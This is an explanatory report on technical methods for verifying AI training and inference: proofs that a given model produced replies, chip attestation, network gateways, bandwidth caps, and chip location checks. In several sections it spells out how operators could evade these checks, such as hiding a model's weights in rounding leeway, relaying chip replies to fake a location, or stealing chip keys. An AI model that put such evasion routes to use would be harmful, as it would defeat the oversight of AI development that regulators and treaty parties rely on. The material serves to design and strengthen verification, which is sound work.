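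Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the operator claims that two matrices A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096, multiply to give C. Computing the product takes about 137 billion operations. The checker can instead pick a list of 4,096 random numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 100 million operations. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ.

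Proof systems for language models apply more elaborate versions of this idea to every step of the calculation, and they use commitments so that the checker never has to see the matrices. The operator mixes random values into the committed data, so the checker learns nothing about the weights from the few numbers it sees. The checker's random choices come from hashing the operator's earlier messages, so the operator cannot pick convenient ones, and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the operator.

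Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The number of requests is limited because each one uses up some of the random masking.

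Such proofs were far slower until recently. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's own comparison, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents another fast system, which proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip.

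| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 32 billion weights, all used for every token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Computing time | About 72 to 94 times that of processing the same prompts with ordinary software | 41 to 50 times that of processing the same tokens with Sable's own software |
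| Hides the weights | Yes | No, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

FlashProve's overhead would be smaller relative to writing replies, which is slower than reading prompts. An operator also does not have to prove every reply. If it records all its replies and the verifier then picks 1% of them at random, the proofs would take roughly as much computing time as processing all the prompts once more. That might be acceptable for a model under close supervision.

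However, the proofs cover an approximation of the model. Their equations require whole numbers, while ordinary AI software uses floating-point numbers and rounds differently on different chips, so FlashProve proves the output of an integer-only version of the model. Solberg reports that when both versions always choose the highest-scoring token, FlashProve's integer version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%.

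The chance of a mismatch grows with the length of the reply. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about 3% of 50-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that in Anthropic's test, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the integer version at every position. An honest operator who serves the ordinary model would therefore often fail a check that requires every position to match.

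FlashProve also has a looser check, which accepts a reply if its tokens are close enough to the integer version's first choices. Ticong points out that passing this check does not establish how the text was generated. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, and it does not check random choices, whereas Sable checks every token and the random choices.

Solberg solves this by serving the integer model itself, so that the proof covers exactly what users receive. The software generates replies at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. The loss of quality seems modest. Two other models in integer form scored within 1.6 percentage points of their 16-bit versions on a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 points on a test of school mathematics. A fixed program converts the 16-bit weights to integers, so the verifier could repeat the conversion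 and confirm that the integer model was made from the declared weights.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves randomly sampled parts of its computation within set tolerances. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with samples. Sampling takes less computation than a full proof but can miss more cheating. With Song's default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times the work. The evidence also comes from much smaller models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

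None of these systems could cover the running example yet. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and the example uses all 400 billion weights for each token, about 25 times as many as Llama 4 Maverick uses. The commitment also has to come from someone the verifier trusts, as Ticong notes, because otherwise the operator could commit to the wrong model and give valid proofs that its replies came from that model. A treaty verifier could avoid this by checking the commitment against the final weights in the re-run training records.

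Song also explains that such a proof shows the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip did the work. One site could produce all the proofs while the other two run an undeclared model. So although proofs are good evidence of what users receive, they are poor evidence of what each site in the three-site run is doing.

Anthropic thinks such proofs could support agreements to slow AI development by helping to verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). A regulator that had approved a particular model could use them to check that a company serves only that model. Companies also have their own reasons to develop the technology, such as detecting an insider who tampers with a model, according to the page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

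Proving a whole training run this way is much further from being practical. If training had the same 72-fold overhead, the example's 30,000 chips would need almost seven years to prove 35 days of work. Jin and colleagues mention one system that proves training, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the weights.

### What the weights reveal about training compute

A verifier that has the final weights can count them to get P in the training compute formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, but it can't read the number of training tokens, D, from the file. A model that starts training with 400 billion weights still has 400 billion at the end, however many tokens it was trained on.

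Estimating the number of training tokens from a model's size is unreliable. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a given amount of compute. For the example's model, that would be 8 trillion tokens and 1.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the hypothetical treaty limit, but the true figure is 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers often train for much longer than the rule of thumb because a small, thoroughly trained model is cheaper to use. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on about 250 tokens per weight. At that ratio, training the example's model would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than 12 times the first estimate.

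For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier also needs to know what share of the weights the model uses for each token. This share depends on a software setting, which the operator could misstate. Running the model with different settings might expose a false claim, because the model should work best with the setting used in training.

A full checkpoint contains more information about training than the weights alone. It usually includes a count of training steps, which the verifier could multiply by the number of tokens per step to estimate how many tokens were processed in training. But the operator can edit the count.

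The verifier could instead measure how well the model predicts new text. Models trained with more compute generally do this better, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. If the declared model predicted text as well as similar models trained with three times its declared compute, the operator might not have declared all of the training. If it did much worse than expected, some of the declared operations might have been used to train another model.

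Both signs have innocent explanations. Better data, a better training method or a good teacher model can produce a strong model with less compute, and a developer can waste compute through poor choices. There seems to be no public test of how accurately anyone can estimate a large language model's training compute from its weights alone. Without one, such an estimate could give the verifier a reason to investigate but would be weak evidence of a violation.

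Some of the work also leaves no trace that the verifier could measure, such as repeated steps, recalculated activations and discarded synthetic text. The final weights could be exactly the same without it. To count this work, the verifier needs records of the chips' activity made while they were running.

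## Records signed by chips and captured on network cables

While the chips are running, they could sign reports about what they do, or devices on the network cables could capture the data going in and out. A distant verifier can receive both kinds of record over the internet. Inspectors would still have to visit occasionally, because an operator could tamper with a chip or lay an extra cable.

### How a chip signs a report

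A chip that signs reports holds a private key, a secret number that the operator must not be able to read or replace. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the private key can produce one. The manufacturer vouches for the chip's key with a certificate.

A signature proves little if the operator controls the software that selects what to sign. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by having the chip check, when it starts, that the manufacturer has approved its firmware and operating system, and run only approved versions. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who distrusts the manufacturer could revoke the manufacturer's key and take over approving the software.

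Attestation uses the key to prove to someone far away which software a chip has loaded:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
2. The hardware hashes the software it loaded at launch and signs the hash together with the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against that of the software it expects.

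*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes servers that need two such reports, one from the Intel processor and one from the Nvidia AI chip.

Confidential Computing uses hardware to keep a program's memory out of reach of whoever runs the machine, and to encrypt data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip. Companies mostly use it to keep secrets from their cloud provider, but it also lets two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. An operator could supply encrypted weights and a verifier an encrypted test, and the hardware would release both only to a program that each side had inspected. Only the signed result would leave the hardware. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

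### From a signed report to a training history

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software that a chip loaded, but not the text it then processed or the weights it produced. To record these, Baker and colleagues propose that approved system software produce workload certificates during the run. A certificate for one segment of the run could contain hashes of the starting weights, the code, the text and the final weights. If each certificate's starting-weights hash matches the previous certificate's final-weights hash, the verifier can follow the chain from the random starting weights to the finished model without seeing any weights. In the three-site run, each site's certificates would also need hashes of the updates it sent and received.

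The system software has to identify which numbers in memory are the weights. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare them and that the software check the declaration against the code and how data moves. An operator could try to disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output, and nobody has a complete method for detecting that.

A certificate could also record how many operations the chip performed. This would remove the uncertainty about utilisation, which can otherwise change a compute estimate by a factor of three. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but that the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so they offer little protection against cheating. Asad and Grunseid also found that Nvidia's tools for profiling a chip's work are disabled in Confidential Computing mode because they might leak protected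 data.

Ansari describes a proposal for a purpose-built meter that would put 10,000 small security circuits on a chip, using less than 1% of the space on an H100. No such meter exists yet, even as a prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the meters.

Operators could also withhold certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has issued, which can only go up. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, the verifier can tell that one is missing. The verifier could also add up the chip-hours on all the certificates and compare the total with the hours that the chips were available.

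Another way to cheat is to connect ordinary chips, which sign nothing, to compliant ones. To prevent this, chips could be designed to exchange data only with chips that have a valid certificate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypting the links between chips, which could help prove which chips took part in a run. The same feature could limit how many chips can work together.

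### Groups of eight chips, and soon 72

Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so protecting each one separately is not enough. Nvidia states that its current HGX B200 and B300 servers support Confidential Computing across groups of up to eight chips, with encrypted links between them.

Encrypting the traffic between chips slows training somewhat. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200 chips, it accounted for the entire 11% to 13% increase in training time with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, training took 24% longer. Arithmetic inside each chip was hardly affected.

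The example has 10,000 chips at each site, or 1,250 groups of eight, and the groups also have to exchange data with each other. Normally a chip can send data from its memory straight to the network, but Confidential Computing blocks this on the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested. The data instead goes through the main processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, which would probably slow down by more than 13%.

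Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes a larger unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which protects a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Nvidia's partners were to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A site would still need 139 of these racks.

The chips' attestation reports also don't cover everything that controls where data can go. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested protected groups of chips on a B300 server, which its owner can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two chips exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, and groups of four started up correctly, but a software fault prevented a full test with eight. The reports covered the chips but not the program that controls the switches between them or the routing tables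 that determine where data can go. The server's owner controls both. A cloud customer may be willing to trust the owner, but in verification the owner is the operator whose claims are being checked.

### Why Baker and colleagues doubt present chips

Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably break the security features of current AI chips, partly because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features in products from leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. Security has improved in some products, such as iPhones, which are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. But Baker and colleagues found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside researchers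 to attack their products.

Rival states would also have to trust the chip's supply chain. A designer or manufacturer could build in a hidden weakness, and China would have little reason to trust a signature that depends on an American company's key. Inspectors looking for hidden circuits would have to strip a chip layer by layer under a microscope, which destroys it. They could do this to a random sample, but they would also need the chip's secret design for comparison.

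A manufacturer can correct some firmware after a chip is sold, but it can't change the circuits or, often, the first start-up instructions. Flaws in those parts remain until the chip is replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 30,000 chips in the three-site run would cost $900 million.

Distance makes a stolen key especially damaging. An operator who extracted the private key from one chip could use any computer to sign false reports that would look the same as real ones to a verifier in another country.

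Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They agree that adding new security features to chips would be slow and politically difficult, but they base one of their two main schemes on the Confidential Computing that chips already have. The scheme assumes that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Monitoring would make physical tampering much harder, but it would not stop an operator from exploiting a design flaw through software. Harack and colleagues call for more research on whether Confidential Computing can withstand very sophisticated attacks.

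Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear safeguards. That standard is reasonable for physical attacks, but a software attack may leave no trace. Signed reports from today's chips therefore seem useful to a regulator overseeing a company that has a lot to lose, but too weak to be a treaty's only evidence against a state.

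### Measurement records that nobody can quietly edit

A power meter or an operation counter produces thousands of readings, which someone reduces to a single figure. That figure can be false even if the instrument worked perfectly. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, address this with a chain of hashes. Each reading has a hash, each calculated value, such as an average, comes with its formula and the hashes of the readings it uses, and each published figure contains the hash of its calculation. An auditor with a copy of the archive can repeat every calculation offline, and any later change to a reading breaks the chain.

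They built such a record for speed tests of AI chips, with 240 observations. The record also contains checks that the chips multiplied matrices correctly, which use random numbers much as the proof systems for model replies do. They found that a cheat who knew the random numbers in advance could pass off a matrix product that was wrong by half its size, and could fool four machines that ran the same check. Calculating the random numbers from the claimed result, as those proof systems do, solved the problem.

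If the operator sent the latest hash to the verifier every day, the operator could not rewrite the previous day's readings at any of the three sites, but could still feed the instrument a false reading. Alpay and Başaran therefore say such records have to be combined with secure hardware, such as a sealed meter with its own signing key.

### Where to tap a network

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Because it is separate from the AI chips, its makers can design it for security, and the verifier can replace it if it proves flawed.

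Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues point out that these connections carry terabytes a second, use proprietary technology, and are sometimes part of the same package as the chip. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to modify. A tap that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrives. If the chips use Confidential Computing, a tap between them captures only encrypted data, and the operator would have to give the keys to a machine that both sides trust or do without the encryption.

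*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the network at the edge of the data centre instead, where far less data passes. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre, including traffic to the operator's own sites, would go through a gateway. The chips could still do hidden work, but the gateway would make it hard to get the results out.

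### One packet's path through the gateway

Networks send data in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which is the data itself. Suppose a packet carries a small piece of a training update from one site to another. It reaches the gateway before the operator encrypts it for the outside network, and then goes through these steps:

1. Cleaning. The sender can choose some numbers in the header freely, and could use them to send a secret message. A data centre that opens a connection can pick from about 28,000 port numbers, for example, which is enough to hide 15 bits. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right machine.
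2. Re-timing. Pauses between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. Hashing. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the payload, usually together with those of many other packets. The hash goes to the verifier on a separate optical fibre, and the packet goes on to its destination.
4. Timestamping. The operator receives a copy of the hash at practically the same moment as the verifier, so both can record the time and neither can change it later unnoticed.

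The random numbers for the first step must not come from one side alone, since that side could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The devices do this in advance to avoid delaying packets.

The two sides can watch each other's devices through passive splitters, so neither has to trust a processor the other controls. A passive splitter is an optical component that diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre, and it has no processor or software that anyone could reprogram. The operator uses one to check that only correct hashes go to the verifier. The operator also re-times the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is encoding secrets in the pauses between them. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the operator didn't alter the hashes.

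A hash can reveal its input if there are few enough possibilities to try them all. If a payload contained a single token of a model's reply, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together. Training updates don't have this problem because each piece is far too long to guess.

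### What the gateway needs and what gets past it

Nobody has built or tested the complete gateway, but its parts exist. Stock exchanges already use precise timestamping taps, and other researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design also assumes that no data can leave the site any other way. Someone has to check the building for extra cables and hidden radio transmitters, and search people and equipment on the way out. Researchers have shown that computers can send signals through power lines or as heat. The rest of the design depends on this physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

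Some hidden messages would pass through the gateway because it cleans headers but not payloads. A verifier who recomputes a model's replies has to allow for small rounding differences, and an operator can use that leeway to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips did nothing but generate replies, they could carry around 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 10,000 chips at one of the example's sites would take about 37 days to leak its 800-gigabyte model.

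Training updates might leave much more room for hidden data. Each update in the example contains 400 billion numbers. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, the operator could perhaps hide 50 gigabytes in each update by using the last bit of every number. Sixteen updates would then be enough to hide a second model of the same size, and at one update every 83 minutes, that would take less than a day. This is a strong reason to prefer re-runs that match to the last bit for anything that crosses the gateway.

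The operator also has to keep the data behind the hashes, or it cannot answer questions about them. If the sites exchange updates at every step, each sends 240,000 terabytes in 35 days. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing that would cost about €4.3 million per site. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, each site sends 480 terabytes, which would take about €9,000 worth of drives to store.

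### The trusted cluster, where hashes are opened

The verifier holds only hashes, so it needs somewhere to examine the data behind them. It can use a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides have secured. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to the cluster, along with everything needed to repeat the work. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work as it would a training segment, and reports only whether the check passed.

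Both sides have to guard the facility, because the verifier could not trust the results if the operator alone controlled it, and the operator would be handing over its most valuable secrets if the verifier did. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply, secure and run the computers, while the operator controls everything that leaves the building. The operator's guards would supervise the staff, check them for storage devices on the way out, and shield the room against radio signals. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together.

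A re-run matches most closely when the cluster uses the same model of chip as the operator, but if the verifier distrusts that model, the cluster's chips could have the same hidden flaws. Other hardware would give a looser match. The cluster could instead imitate the operator's chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

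The cluster does not have to be near any of the sites. A four-terabyte checkpoint takes about an hour and 47 minutes to send over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. One cluster could therefore serve all three sites, though it would hold secrets from all of them.

### Comparing both ends of a link

The fastest link that Google DeepMind used between regions ran at 5 gigabits a second. Sending an 800-gigabyte update at that speed takes about 21 minutes, which is far too long if the sites exchange updates at every ten-second step. It fits easily if they train separately for 500 steps at a time, because exchanges are then 83 minutes apart.

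With a gateway at each end, the verifier gets two independent records of every transfer. If the hashes match, the update that left one site is the update that reached the other. If a site declares that it sent an update but the gateway at the other end has no record of it, the declaration or the record is wrong. Both gateways have to divide the data into the same pieces before hashing, or the hashes will differ even when the data is the same. Small clock errors matter little because the transfers are 83 minutes apart.

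These records also help show where the operator computed an update, which re-running segments cannot do. The daily random numbers described earlier can show only that the update is recent. If the gateway records show that nothing as large as an update came in from an undeclared location, chips inside the site most likely computed it. Someone could still have brought the update in on a drive, so this inference again depends on physical monitoring.

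Recording traffic at both ends gives some protection against a government that refuses to allow a gateway. If one of the three countries refused, the gateways in the other two would still record everything their sites exchanged with the site in that country. They would miss anything that site sent to a fourth site.

### Limiting traffic between sites

The verifier could also cap the capacity of the links, so that distant sites could not combine their chips on one model. Scher and Thiergart have explored this kind of limit. For the example's model, the effect would be as follows:

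| Limit for each site | Time to send one 800 GB update | Most updates in 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| 640 gigabits a second | 10 seconds | About 300,000 |
| 5 gigabits a second | 21 minutes | About 2,400 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.8 hours | About 470 |
| 100 megabits a second | 18 hours | 47 |
| 10 megabits a second | 7.4 days | 4 |

A limit of 5 gigabits a second would prevent the sites from exchanging updates at every step, but it would not prevent training with DiLoCo, which needs only about 600 exchanges. Preventing that would take a limit well below 1 gigabit a second. At 100 megabits a second, the sites would train separately for about 6,400 steps between exchanges. The DiLoCo test described earlier exchanged updates every 500 steps, so it is a poor guide to how much worse the model would be with such long gaps. An operator could also shorten each transfer, for example by sending each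 number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would allow four times as many exchanges.

Such low limits are impractical for a site that also serves the public. Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately high estimate is that 100,000 chips generating replies would send about 320 gigabits a second, so 10,000 chips would send about 32. A site with that much capacity could send a whole update in a little over three minutes. The limit would therefore have to apply only to traffic between sites, and the operator could try to get around it by sending updates through someone who appears to be a customer. Low limits are better suited to sites that the operator declares are only for training.

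Couriers carrying drives are another way around a bandwidth limit. One 28-terabyte drive can hold 35 copies of the model, and one courier trip a day would allow almost as many exchanges as a 100-megabit-per-second link.

For a permitted run across several sites, the limit could be set slightly above the declared traffic, which would leave little room to train a second model over the same links. A site could still train one by itself. At the rate in the example, one site would reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 2 × 10^25 operations in 58 days without sending anything to the others.

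## Where the chips are and whether any site is missing

Inspectors can install a gateway or a power meter only at a site they know about. Even there, they need to be sure that the chips in front of them are the ones the operator declared. A declaration of hardware therefore makes three separate claims:

1. This chip is genuine. It is the declared model with the declared identity, not a replica.
2. This chip is at the stated place.
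3. The operator has no other chips that it should have declared.

The verifier can test the identity and location of each declared chip, but these tests cannot show that there are no undeclared chips. All 30,000 declared chips in the example could be genuine and in the right place while another 30,000 train a second model in a fourth data centre.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A signal takes time to travel, so a very quick reply must come from nearby. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a verifier could use this with landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. As in attestation, a server sends the chip a new random number to sign, but it also times the reply and converts the time into a distance.

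Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 12 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,200 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and every router adds a delay. A direct radio link would be faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,800 km.

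A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. If the round trip takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 km away, or it could be nearby, with its reply delayed by network congestion or by the operator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a chip as being in a forbidden place unless its replies rule that out.

Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart, and a chip's replies put it within 800 km of one and 900 km of the other. The chip must then be in the lens-shaped area where the two circles overlap, which is about 200 km wide and 800 km long. A third server off to one side could shrink this area further.

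Some methods aim for more precision by learning how long replies usually take over a given distance on the local network, but this gives up part of the physical guarantee. If replies from 600 km away usually take 12 milliseconds, the verifier will take 12 milliseconds to mean 600 km, but an operator who rents a direct fibre line could reply as quickly from 1,200 km away. An attacker could also tamper with a landmark server's clock. O'Gara and colleagues recommend taking many measurements from many well-protected servers, and cite a method that still works when some of the servers are compromised.

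All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip, because a decoy at the declared site could use a stolen key to answer for a chip that is somewhere else. Operators have physical access to their chips, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Computing keys to withstand advanced physical attacks.

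If the keys are safe, the verifier could challenge all 30,000 chips in the example within the same minute, so the operator could not move chips between sites to have them counted twice. But the challenge only places a chip within an area hundreds of kilometres across, so the operator could take 1,000 chips to a warehouse 50 km away, connect them to the internet there, and still pass. This matters less for export controls, which are mostly about which country a chip is in, than for a treaty verifier, who needs the chips to be in the building with the meters.

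### How much distance an unsteady network hides

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version of the method already works on Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They note that a chip can reply only once it is installed and online, so the method would miss a diversion during shipping or storage.

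Accuracy is less certain. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in different parts of the world as an open question, and the most detailed recent figures come from a simulation. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, studied how far an operator could move a chip if it relayed the chip's replies over fibre to the approved site. The verifier has to accept the slowest honest reply, or nearly the slowest, so the operator can use up the difference between slow and fast replies:

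hidden distance = 200 km per millisecond × (slowest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2

Every millisecond of variation hides about 100 km. In the simulation, honest replies over an ordinary 5G mobile network took between 17 and 56 milliseconds, which leaves room to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. Over a low-latency form of 5G, the variation was only 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km. The table gives the share of replies that the verifier would reject as too slow:

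| Length of the relay | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary 5G performs so badly because a device has to wait its turn to transmit. A reply that is ready a few milliseconds late can often still be sent in the same turn, so the extra delay disappears.

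Even an honest chip replies too late in about one of every 1,000 checks. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a rule that permanently disables a chip after one late reply, it shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. A looser rule, which flags a chip after nine late replies in 1,000 checks, flagged none of the honest chips, all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, and 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay.

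These results assume that a single chip is using the base station, with no other traffic. The design also needs a base station at each site, run by someone other than the operator. It can't help with chips already in use because it needs a radio inside the chip's package.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the US Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres, in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has been developing checks that estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that US officials can audit which chips those providers have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News'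 *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia's reporting software seems to have limited value against a dishonest operator. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the software and can disable or remove it. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the software also sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled chips by itself. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

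The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Chipmakers would have to track the chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

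Besides signal delay, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts regular on-site audits, or certificates from a US company that keeps control of the chips. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that signal delay was also the cheapest option, Infobae reports in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

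The Act would be at best a partial solution for a treaty. It would help the US government find exported American chips, but it would not cover chips that stay in the United States or those that Huawei makes in China. It also would not reveal who is using a chip.

### Recognising a chip by its hardware

A verifier who fears that operators will extract keys could identify chips by their physical quirks. Manufacturing makes each chip's hardware slightly different, and Tee and Happel found a way to measure the differences with software alone. Their program has a chip's many processing units try to add 1 to a shared counter at the same time, and records the order in which they succeed. The hardware differences make that order characteristic of the chip.

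The program takes a random number as input, and a different number gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program on it with many random numbers and stores the fingerprints. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of these numbers and compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones. The verifier uses each number only once, so the operator can't replay an old answer.

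Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200 chips. A single new fingerprint matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Running the program twice and using the better match raised this to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. The true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong identifications at a site with 10,000 chips. It could be even higher at such a site, because the program would have to distinguish each chip from 9,999 others instead of 23.

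The test also always picked the closest match among the registered chips, so it would match an unregistered decoy to one of them. The verifier would need a rule for rejecting poor matches, and the accuracy figures do not measure how well such a rule would work.

Combining fingerprints with signal delay is difficult because each fingerprinting run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who ran the program 1% faster, for instance by raising the clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this problem. They have yet to test whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or travel, and whether an operator could simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers.

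Registration would also take time. Tee and Happel stored eight fingerprints for each random number. Doing the same for one check a day over five years would take about 12 hours per chip.

### Inspectors, returned chips and registries

The established alternative is on-site inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against export records. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too expensive for routine use.

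Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment actually runs. The strongest test would be to have a powered-on chip sign a message with its key.

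Inspectors may also be denied full access to a site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that the company had visited a Malaysian data centre in connection with a customer, Megaspeed, and was not allowed to open certain boxes. Nvidia then suspended shipments to Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

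A video inspection is cheaper than a site visit, but an operator could fake the video with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an auditor direct the camera live and ask staff to do unexpected things, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

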